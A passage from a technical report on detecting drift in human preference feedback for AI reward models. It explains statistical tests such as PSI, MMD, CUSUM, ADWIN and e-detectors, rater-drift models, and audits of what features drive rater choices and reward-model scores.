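where L_text and L_full are the two models' losses. If the text-only model has a loss of 1.2 and the full model 0.4, the weight is 0.75. If the text-only model finds the comparison easy and has a loss of 0.1, the weight drops to 0.2. Training then concentrates on comparisons in which wording gives the wrong answer or none. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell slightly, to 90.2%. The results may not carry over fully to human preference data, because AI models supplied the judgements in one dataset, VLFeedback, and POVID's rejected answers were artificial.

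A reward model with this fault would also make a poor monitor. Its scores might barely move if users started uploading medical scans instead of holiday photos, but could move a lot after a harmless change in writing style. The company can test for the fault by scoring the same answers with the right picture, with no picture and with a picture from another question. If the ranking stays the same on questions that need the picture, the model is probably not using it.

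### Setting a baseline for each modality

Video takes time to play, as speech does, and has the visual qualities of images, but it also adds motion and the timing of sound. None of the experiments above included video, so their figures can't serve as a baseline for it. Raters who watch two clips in turn may favour the second, as they did with speech and text, but the company would have to measure how strongly. It should also record whether the sound was on, how large the screen was and whether the clips played side by side.

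None of these studies compares regions in more than one modality either. Broukhim and colleagues recruited only in the United States, and DIVE groups people by ethnicity, age and gender, not region. The company therefore can't assume that a regional gap in text also exists in speech. To find out, it could randomly assign raters in each region to read or hear the same replies. Suppose the blunter reply wins 80% of the time in region A and 40% in region B among readers, but 70% and 50% among listeners, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. With 400 independent judgements in each of the four groups, the standard error of that 20-point change is about 4.6 points, which makes the change easy to detect. Detecting a five-point change would take far more data.

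Some quantities mean the same thing in every modality, but most need a baseline of their own.

| Quantity | Can the company compare it across modalities? |
|---|---|
| Each region's share of judgements | Yes |
| Which response wins | Only if randomly assigned raters judge the same content |
| Agreement between raters | No, and images need a baseline for each pair of generators |
| Average scores and score gaps | No |
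| Time per comparison | No |
| Effect of order or length | No |
| Reward model accuracy | No, because some comparisons are harder than others |

For quantities that need separate baselines, the company can compare each change with the normal variation in that medium. Suppose agreement falls by five points in both text and speech. If it normally varies from month to month by two points in text and five in speech, the fall is 2.5 times the normal variation in text but within the normal range in speech, so only the fall in text would justify an investigation.

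## Which statistical tests detect a change in feedback?

Once the company knows how much its feedback normally varies, it can test whether a new batch differs by more than that. But a test only detects changes in the data it compares. Comparing prompts from March and September may reveal that people now ask more personal questions, but it can't show whether raters still judge the same answers the same way. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) therefore proposes separate tests for changes in the inputs (here, prompts and responses), in the labels (raters' choices), and in the labels that the same inputs receive.

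| Method | What it compares | Shifts it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Shares of prompts, responses or raters in each category | Prompt, response, composition | Changes within a category |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Old and new text | Prompt, response | Changes in raters or their judgements |
| Classifier test | Old and new text | Prompt, response | The same, and most changes in small samples |
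| Anchor items | Choices on fixed comparisons | Composition, judgement | Changes that affect only new kinds of prompt |
| Many-facet Rasch model with dates | Scores from identified raters | Judgement, rater by rater | Changes shared by all raters, unless they also score anchor items |

### Comparing old and new text

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their loan applicants have changed. To use it on prompts, the company sorts them into categories and works out each category's share in both periods:

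PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose technical questions fall from 60% to 45% of prompts, personal questions rise from 30% to 40%, and all others rise from 10% to 15%. The population stability index (PSI) adds one term for each category, here 0.043, 0.029 and 0.020, for a total of 0.09. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 shows no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more shows a substantial change. But if raters pick the blunter answer to 90% of technical questions, 30% of personal ones and 60% of the rest, the change in prompts alone lowers the overall preference for bluntness from 69% to 61.5%.

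The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. With ten categories and 200 prompts in each period, the PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance about a third of the time, so the company would keep getting false alarms from small regions. With 10,000 prompts in each period, the PSI exceeds 0.0034 by chance only 5% of the time, so the company could detect much smaller changes. The PSI is infinite if a category is empty in one period, which will happen whenever people start asking about something new.

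Free text has no ready-made categories. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) creates them from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The method groups the old embeddings into clusters, assigns each new text to the nearest cluster and compares each cluster's share of the old and new texts. Using more clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gains levelled off at between six and ten. The results are dated because the embedding models are several years old. Some of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software.

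Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings without sorting them into categories. It uses a similarity score, k, which is close to 1 for two texts with nearly the same embedding and close to 0 for very different ones. In words, the estimate given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

where the first two averages leave out each text's similarity to itself. If the average similarity is 0.50 among old prompts, 0.52 among new ones and 0.45 between old and new, MMD² is 0.12. To find out whether this could be chance, the company shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The result doesn't show what changed, and the calculation becomes slow with large samples because it compares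 every pair of texts.

A classifier test is easier to interpret. The company trains a classifier on half of the data to tell old prompts from new ones, then tests it on the other half. If old and new prompts are equally common and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of 54% on 1,000 held-out prompts would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The company can also read the prompts that the classifier most confidently labelled as new.

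The best-known comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which added artificial shifts to two collections of small images. The classifier test detected 21% of the shifts from 100 new images, 51% from 1,000 and 67% from 10,000. The best version of MMD detected 43% from 100 images and 61% from 1,000. Separate tests on each output of an existing image classifier detected more than either method, with 47%, 70% and 79% at the three sample sizes.

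A statistically significant difference can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes had slightly different shapes. They checked for harm and found none. A classifier can probably also tell the responses of two chatbot versions apart, perhaps by punctuation alone, so the test adds little after a planned model update. The test is more useful for prompts and for unannounced changes.

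### Anchor items

Because raters judge the same anchor items repeatedly, a change in the answers should reflect a change in the raters. The company can track anchor agreement, the share of judgements that match the choice most raters made when the company first used the item. In the earlier kappa example, both raters reversed their preferences but still agreed with each other 75% of the time. If the blunter answer had been the reference for every item, anchor agreement would have fallen from 67.5% to 32.5%.

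Many projects already insert similar items to check quality. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an AI company using raters' answers to "golden questions" to estimate the quality of their work and set their pay. Questions with an obvious answer are good for catching careless raters, but the answers barely change when raters' tastes do. Suppose raters come to like bluntness less, cutting every score gap by 0.3. A blunt answer that used to win 50% of the time now wins 43%, and one that used to win 80% now wins 75%, but one that used to win 98% still wins 97%. The company therefore needs some anchors on which people are closely divided.

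Average anchor agreement can also hide this kind of change. If the blunter answer is the reference for half the anchors and the gentler answer is the reference for the other half, the same change in taste lowers agreement from 80% to 75% on the first half and raises it to 84% on the second, so the average hardly changes. The company should also track how often raters pick the blunter answer.

A small set of repeats may contain few changes that a test can use. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, and the researchers hid 80 repeats among each annotator's items. The first annotator gave the same label to 61 repeats and the second to 67. The researchers applied McNemar's test, which ignores unchanged answers and checks whether the changes mostly go in one direction. The first annotator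 had switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times. The second had switched to it twice and never away from it. Neither result was significant.

The second annotator called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Only two of the items they labelled twice switched between "annoying" and "not annoying", which is too few to tell whether their standard had changed. With two switches, the lowest p-value McNemar's test can give is 0.5, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six switches in the same direction.

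Anchors work best when the judge is an AI model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had AI judges repeatedly score a fixed set of anchor items that people had already labelled. Changes in the chatbot being evaluated could not affect these items, so any systematic change in the gap between the AI's scores and the human labels had to come from the judge. If the anchor scores triggered an alarm before the main monitor did, or shortly after, the method attributed the change to the judge. When Li gave a judge stricter scoring instructions, this rule identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

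With human raters, the company would have to rule out more explanations. New people may have joined, so it should compare raters who worked in both periods before it concludes that anyone's judgement has changed. Raters may recognise an item and repeat their old answer from memory, or they may judge the item against whatever they have just read. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) raises this second problem for examinations and other assessments. An anchor written by last year's model may look worse next to this year's responses, so a response shift could still affect the results. Showing each anchor after the same few items would reduce this effect.

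### Models of rater drift from educational testing

Examiners have long had to separate a weak essay from a strict marker. The many-facet Rasch model does this by estimating the quality of each essay, the difficulty of each task and the severity of each marker together. Applied to scores for AI responses, it is

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − step_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, P_(k−1) is the probability of a score one point lower, and step_k is how hard it is to earn that extra point. On a pass-or-fail criterion with difficulty and step both at 0, a response of quality 1 would pass 73% of the time with a rater of severity 0 and 62% with a rater of severity 0.5. Estimating each rater's severity every month would show which raters have become stricter.

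This only works if different raters score some of the same responses. Otherwise, a low score could come from a bad response or a harsh rater. The model also can't set the absolute level of severity on its own. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which applies the model to tests of how well people read charts, fixed the average severity at zero. If the company did this separately each month and all its raters became stricter together, the model would attribute the lower scores to worse responses. Holding the quality of the anchor items constant across months would solve this.

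The basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and stay that way. Mignemi and colleagues relax both assumptions by giving each rater a discrimination parameter, which describes how sharply their scores separate good responses from bad ones, and letting it change smoothly over a sequence of ratings. A tired rater might start giving everything a middling score, which would lower their discrimination even if their average severity stayed the same. The model also includes a term for the effect of the previous item.

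Some annotators get worse within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who sorted small pictures into categories with an average accuracy of 94.9%. The accuracy of 18 of them fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. Some of these annotators failed attention checks, but others passed and declined more gradually. A monitor that tracked only average accuracy could miss these declines.

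Choices between two responses need a different model, because a strict rater is strict about both and the severity cancels out. The company can instead let the rater's personal taste in the earlier Bradley–Terry formula, u_i, depend on the date:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B) + u_i(t) × (b(A) − b(B))

A steady fall in u_i(t) means rater i is coming to like bluntness less. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (Li, Wang and Rinaldo, 2022) describes an older method for finding the dates on which the Bradley–Terry scores themselves jumped. Those dates would help the company match a jump to a change of vendor or instructions, but they wouldn't prove the cause on their own.

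### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

Suppose a slice produces 100 anchor judgements a week and agreement is normally 80%. The standard error is four points, so an ordinary test on a single week's data will raise an alarm only if agreement falls below about 72%. It will usually miss a lasting fall to 75%.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects such falls by adding up small shortfalls from week to week. If x_t is the percentage agreement in week t, the running total is

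S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + 77.5 − x_t)

The figure 77.5 is halfway between the normal level and the 75% that the company wants to detect. Weeks below 77.5 raise the total and weeks above it lower the total. The total can't go below zero, so a run of good weeks doesn't offset later bad ones. In this invented series, the true level falls to 75% at the start of week 6, and the company sets the alarm threshold at 12.

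| Week | Agreement | 77.5 − agreement | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 76% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 82% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 79% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 75% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 73% | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 77% | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 74% | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 75% | 2.5 | 13.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fifth week after the change, although no single week fell below 72%. A threshold of 8 would have raised it a week earlier, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists two measures for judging such methods: the average time between false alarms (the average run length) and the average delay in detecting a real change. The next table estimates both for this example, assuming weekly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points.

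| Threshold | Average time between false alarms in one slice | Average time between false alarms across 40 slices | Average delay in detecting a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 12 | 225 weeks | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 16 | 800 weeks | 20 weeks | 7 weeks |

Doubling the threshold from 8 to 16 makes false alarms about 13 times rarer but adds only about three weeks to the delay. That is probably a good trade for a company that retrains its model every few months, but the resulting seven-week delay is long for one that retrains several times a day on user feedback.

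The company needs to know the normal level to use CUSUM. If the true level is 78% but the company believes it is 80%, false alarms will be much more frequent. This version also detects only falls, so detecting rises would require a second running total that adds up excesses over 82.5%.

### ADWIN and the choice of window

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs no fixed normal level. It keeps a window of recent judgements and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In its original form, the limit is

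ε = √[(1/2) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of judgements in the two parts, n is their total and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 1,000 judgements in each part and δ at 0.05, the averages must differ by 11 percentage points. An ordinary test at the 5% level would need a difference of only about 3.5 points. ADWIN has to be stricter because it tests many possible splits, although common software uses a tighter limit that takes the variance into account.

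An adaptive window grows while agreement is steady, which makes the averages more precise. After an abrupt change, the window shrinks to the new data. Slow changes are harder to detect. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that what looks like drift depends on which data a method compares. Small windows react quickly and large ones give steadier results, but nobody knows in advance where to split the data.

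Suppose anchor agreement falls by one point a month, from 80% in January to 75% in June. Comparing each month with the one before shows a fall of one point, which would take more than 25,000 judgements a month to detect reliably. Comparing the first three months with the last three shows a fall of three points, and comparing June with January shows the full five. The company should therefore compare each month with a fixed baseline as well as with the month before.

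Gower-Winter and colleagues also object that developers can rarely verify an alarm on real data. Better performance after an alarm doesn't prove the alarm was right, because the developer may have retrained the model in response, and newer training data often help anyway. Anchor items partly solve this problem. If an alarm comes from ordinary choices, the developer can send the same anchors to more raters and check whether the fall recurs.

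### Tests that stay valid under repeated looks

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the company runs it once, at a sample size it chose in advance. If the company runs 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 93%. In experiments with AI judges, Li re-ran an ordinary test after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

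Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. The company starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every anchor judgement by

1 + λ × (0.80 − x)

where x is 1 if the rater agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.3125, each agreement multiplies the stake by 0.9375 and each disagreement multiplies it by 1.25. If true agreement is still 80%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 1.25), so the bets make no profit on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company looks. If agreement has fallen to 75%, the stake grows and typically reaches 20 after about 400 judgements.

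In Li's tests, this method detected a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 runs. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, kept within its limit on false alarms but detected the change only 8% of the time. The first method may do less well with human raters. Li could calculate the judge's starting level exactly by scoring every anchor once, but a company has to estimate it for human raters, who don't always give the same answer twice.

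A stake also shrinks while the feedback is unchanged. After 1,000 judgements at 80% agreement, it has typically fallen to about 0.001. If agreement then drops to 75%, the stake takes about 1,350 more judgements to reach 20, compared with 400 if the drop had come at the start. E-detectors avoid this problem by repeatedly opening new bets, so later evidence doesn't have to make up for all the earlier losses.

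The drawback is a weaker guarantee. *E-detectors* (2022) proves that an alarm threshold of 20 gives an average of at least 20 observations between false alarms, which is too short an interval to be useful here. A company that collects 100 judgements a week in a slice and wants an average of at least two years between false alarms would set the threshold at about 10,400. Even then, false alarms can cluster near the start because the guarantee covers only the average, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. For example, a method that raised its first false alarm in week 1 half the time and in week 199 the other half would still average 100 weeks.

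### How detectors compare in recent benchmarks

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including ones on electricity prices and forest types. The researchers shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, added an artificial change at a random point and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. The table gives some of the average ranks, where 1 is best. In "new labels", the same inputs begin to receive different labels, much as in a judgement shift. In "new inputs", the labels stay the same but the researchers rearrange the input data, which is closer to a prompt or response shift.

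| Detector | New labels, abrupt | New labels, gradual | New inputs, abrupt | New inputs, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| CUSUM | 9.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| ABCD(X), which monitors only inputs | 13.1 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

ABCD(X) was the best detector of abrupt changes in inputs but among the worst at detecting new labels, because it doesn't use labels. A company that monitored only its prompts and responses would have the same weakness. SEED and STEPD, which look for changes in a model's error rate, did well on both kinds of change. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual.

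Another benchmark shows how much such rankings depend on the setup. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Page–Hinkley's overall scores were competitive, yet it was among the worst detectors in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark. Cerqueira and colleagues scored the detectors differently and tuned their settings, while Iovine and colleagues used the defaults.

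A detector's performance also depends on the model whose errors it monitors. On an artificial stream with gradual drift, a detector called DDM raised a false alarm every 238,456 observations on average when it monitored one simple model, but every 1,408 when it monitored another. ADWIN and CUSUM were more stable. With the second model, ADWIN detected changes faster than CUSUM (after 603 observations on average, versus 975) and missed fewer of them (20% versus 40%), but it raised false alarms more often (every 6,846 observations on average, versus every 70,801).

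Neither benchmark uses preference data, and Cerqueira and colleagues assume that the correct label arrives immediately. Their procedure would still help the company choose a detector. The company could take a stable period of its own data, reverse 10% of the choices from a random date onwards, and measure how long each detector takes to raise an alarm. Running the detectors on the unaltered data would show how often they raise false alarms.

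### How many judgements does a test need?

To compare anchor agreement in two periods, the company needs enough judgements to tell a real fall from chance. For a test at 5% significance with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the levels of agreement before and after. For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives about 1,090 judgements in each period. If one in every 20 judgements is an anchor item, the slice has to produce about 21,800 judgements per period.

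The formula assumes that the judgements are independent. Twenty judgements by one rater carry less information than single judgements by 20 raters, because a person who disagrees with the reference on one item is more likely to disagree on others. To allow for this, the company multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the company needs about 2,130 judgements from roughly 106 people. Shared working conditions could have a much larger effect. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, as in the earlier example, the multiplier is 20.9 and the total is about 22,800.

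Asking the same people about the same anchors in both periods can recover some of this precision, because each person's usual taste cancels out. If 20% of the repeated answers change and overall agreement falls by five percentage points, the company needs about 630 repeated pairs to detect the fall. It may still have to account for raters who contribute several pairs, and it will miss any shift caused by new raters.

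### What happens with 40 slices

Ten regions and four modalities make 40 slices. If the company tests each one every week at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms a week, or 104 a year, when nothing has drifted. If the tests are independent, 87% of weeks will have at least one.

Combining all the slices into one test would avoid most of these false alarms but could hide a real problem. A five-point fall in one of 40 equal slices lowers the overall figure by an eighth of a point. In Li's experiment with AI judges, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild fall in quality in a single topic, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

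The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a slice is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.00125. False alarms fall from two a week to one every 20 weeks, but the number of judgements needed to detect a fall from 80% to 75% rises from 1,090 to about 2,300 per slice in each period. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the first with 0.00125, the second with 0.0025, the third with 0.00375 and so on, and flags every slice up to the last one that passes. If the four lowest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni flags one slice and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

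These corrections reduce statistical power most in small regions. In a region with 300 anchor judgements per period, an uncorrected test has a 31% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 75%. With Bonferroni's correction, the chance is 4%. Agreement would have to fall by about 15 points for the corrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Partial pooling, the method behind the hierarchical model of regional preferences, is also cautious with small regions because it shrinks their estimates the most. Suppose the average change is zero and true changes vary between slices with a standard deviation of two points. A ten-point fall would shrink to about eight points in a slice with 4,000 judgements per period, but to about 2.5 points in a slice with 300, where it could easily look like noise. A company may accept this to get fewer false alarms, but people in the small region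 bear most of the risk that a real change is missed.

Pooling also requires enough groups or people to estimate how much they normally vary. Mignemi and colleagues advise against estimating a common distribution of rater characteristics from a small panel, such as five raters. Pooling within a region that has so few raters is therefore unreliable, and borrowing information from other regions assumes that its raters resemble people elsewhere.

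The company can make changes in a small region easier to detect. Bonferroni limits can be unequal as long as they add up to 5%, so the company could give the region a limit of 1% and divide the other 4% among the remaining 39 slices. It could also recruit more raters in the region, or combine several months of data and accept a longer delay. At 300 anchor judgements a month, each period being compared would have to last almost four months without a correction and nearly eight with the standard Bonferroni limit.

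## What can an audit of the dataset and reward model show?

If CUSUM raises an alarm on region A's text feedback, the company knows that raters' choices have changed, but not which qualities of a response they now favour more or less. Blunt answers may be losing because raters have come to dislike bluntness, or because blunt answers now contain more bullet points and raters dislike lists. To find out, the company can check which qualities predict the winning response and which raise the reward model's scores.

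### Features that people can read

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such qualities without listing candidates in advance. It distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways in which a dataset's paired responses tend to differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict raters' choices. If both responses in every pair are equally blunt, the company can't learn from the data whether raters like bluntness, however many choices it collects.

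The method has three steps.

1. Software turns each response into an embedding and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe each difference with 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with its numerical values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.
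3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the effects.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
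| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harm) | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Chatbot Arena's visitors voted against refusals, often choosing toxic content instead, while HH-RLHF's raters rejected answers to requests that should have been refused. A developer that trains on both datasets therefore combines opposite preferences, and increasing Arena's share would shift the combined data towards compliance.

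The sustainability result shows why someone has to read the examples. About 75% of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain why responses that mentioned sustainability lost. They seem to have lost because they raised it when the prompt had nothing to do with it. A reward model could still learn to mark down the subject even when a user asks about it.

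The features capture much, but not all, of what drives choices. They scored 0.67 on average at predicting which response won, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.77 for a trained reward model. Some of Community Alignment's raters also explained their choices in writing. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones. The researchers think embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct, so the method could miss it if hurried raters stopped checking facts.

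The researchers also tested whether the refusal feature affects a reward model. A reward model trained on the original Arena data got only 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on which guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other skills. This is good evidence that the feature had identified harmful labels, although the researchers did not train a chatbot with either reward model.

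### Principles written by a language model

A simpler method is to have a language model explain the choices. In constitutional AI, a developer gives an AI judge written principles to apply. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from the choices to principles that would reproduce them. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices in individual pairs, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers keep those that match the raters' choices more often than they contradict them.

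To check that the principles reflect the data and not the AI's existing preferences, the researchers reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a public dataset. Without principles, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices. When given principles extracted from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the choices in 65 new pairs. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, it matched 34% without principles and 61% with them.

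Applying the same principles to several datasets makes them easy to compare. Responses that emphasized neutrality over information won 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena. These figures come from roughly 3,500 pairs in PRISM and 520 in Arena, so chance can't explain the gap, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters.

Findeis and colleagues' explanation for the unusual regional rankings of the small Mistral and Llama models in PRISM is less convincing. They extracted principles from 30 pairs in which raters from one region chose Mistral and 80 in which raters from another rejected Llama. The principles from the first set favoured concise answers, and those from the second often favoured more detail. But Mistral won every pair in the first set, so if it writes shorter answers than its rivals, such pairs would produce a principle favouring brevity in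 any region. A fairer comparison would include the pairs that Mistral lost, and the same kinds of pair from other regions. The researchers also tested the principles on the same pairs that had produced them.

Several sets of principles can fit the same choices, so a good fit does not prove what the raters were thinking. The two methods also find different preferences. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, and that the older method missed Arena's preference for unsafe answers.

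### Locating the shift

The company can use either method to compare two batches if it applies the same features to both. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, which produced different features each time. To compare datasets, they had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each against the same written feature descriptions. The company could do this for March and September, then record how often the two responses in a pair differ on each feature and how often the response with more of it wins.

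| Feature | Pairs that differ on it, March | September | Win rate, March | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bullet points | 20% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Cites a local law | 2% | 9% | 65% | 65% |
| Opens by praising the user | 15% | 15% | 45% | 56% |

Bullet points have become more common, but raters don't favour them any more than before, which suggests a response shift, probably from a new version of the model. Local laws may appear more often because users now ask more legal questions, which would be a prompt shift. Responses containing praise are as common as before, but raters have begun to prefer them, so the company should look for a change in the raters or their judgement. If this preference has grown just as much among raters who worked in both months, turnover isn't the cause.

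Of the 10,000 pairs in each month, 1,500 differ on praise, so the standard error of the change in the win rate for praise is about 1.8 points. Even after a Bonferroni correction for 32 features, a six-point change would be significant, so the 11-point change clearly is. A small region with 300 pairs a month would have only 45 that differ on praise. The standard error would then be over ten points, and the same change could not be distinguished from noise.

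As with regional gaps, the company should compare win rates within each topic. For example, if Community Alignment's users began asking about green holidays, responses that mention sustainability would start winning.

Composition shift can affect some features more than others. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between raters in Community Alignment, using a model similar to the hierarchical one described earlier. Raters differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, so hiring more people from that minority would weaken the average preference for lists. The researchers also found that some preferences varied by the rater's country, so the same analysis can help locate regional bias.

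### What a reward model has learned

A reward model may fail to learn a quality that raters reward, and it may learn to reward something the developer never intended. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models from OpenAssistant. Both were trained on the same three datasets, and the later one was also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and a positive tone, which a model might learn to reward by accident.

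The researchers then fitted this formula to each model's scores:

score = α + Σ β_f × (1 if the response has feature f, otherwise 0)

Here α is a constant for each prompt and β_f is the feature imprint, the number of points that feature f adds when the other features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this would raise a harmless response's chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one from 30% to 89%. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the later model still rewarded eloquence, but less.

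A company could calculate imprints after every update to its reward model. If the imprint of praise rose between March and September, that would suggest the change in raters' choices had affected the reward model's scores. This check depends on the AI that labels the features, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when they used a different AI. The company should use the same labelling model for both dates, or relabel the old data when it upgrades that model.

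### What the 26% measures

SEAL also introduces "alignment resistance", the percentage of pairs in which the reward model doesn't give the higher score to the response the rater chose. For the later model, it was 26%. This figure is calculated over all 160,800 pairs in the dataset, although the paper's abstract appears to link it to the pairs on which an AI labeller disagreed with the raters. The table shows how the two models compared.

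| Which models matched the rater's choice? | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48% | 86% |
| Only the later one | 26% | 74% |
| Only the earlier one | 8% | 47% |
| Neither | 18% | 34% |

The 26% is the sum of the last two rows; the second row is also 26%, by coincidence. Training on HH-RLHF corrected the ranking in 26% of pairs but reversed a correct ranking in 8%.

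When the later model contradicted a rater, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the data. But the last column can only cover pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, and in 73% of pairs it gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also read examples and often found the two responses indistinguishable. Mismatches were more common when the rejected response had good qualities, such as eloquence, or the chosen one had bad ones, such as sexually explicit content.

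Ambiguous pairs alone could produce a figure this high. If raters' choices were effectively random on half of all pairs, a reward model that ranked all the remaining pairs correctly would still have an alignment resistance of about 25%. The 26% therefore doesn't measure the model's error rate or the share of bad labels. The figure could also rise over time because a new chatbot version writes two very similar responses to each prompt. Tracking the share of pairs that the labelling model marks as ties would help the company recognise this.

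### Edits that reverse a preference

Revel and colleagues also had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model then matched 71% of the raters' choices, down from 74%. Changes in tone had a small but significant effect. The odds of a mismatch rose by 12–13% when either the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one became more positive.

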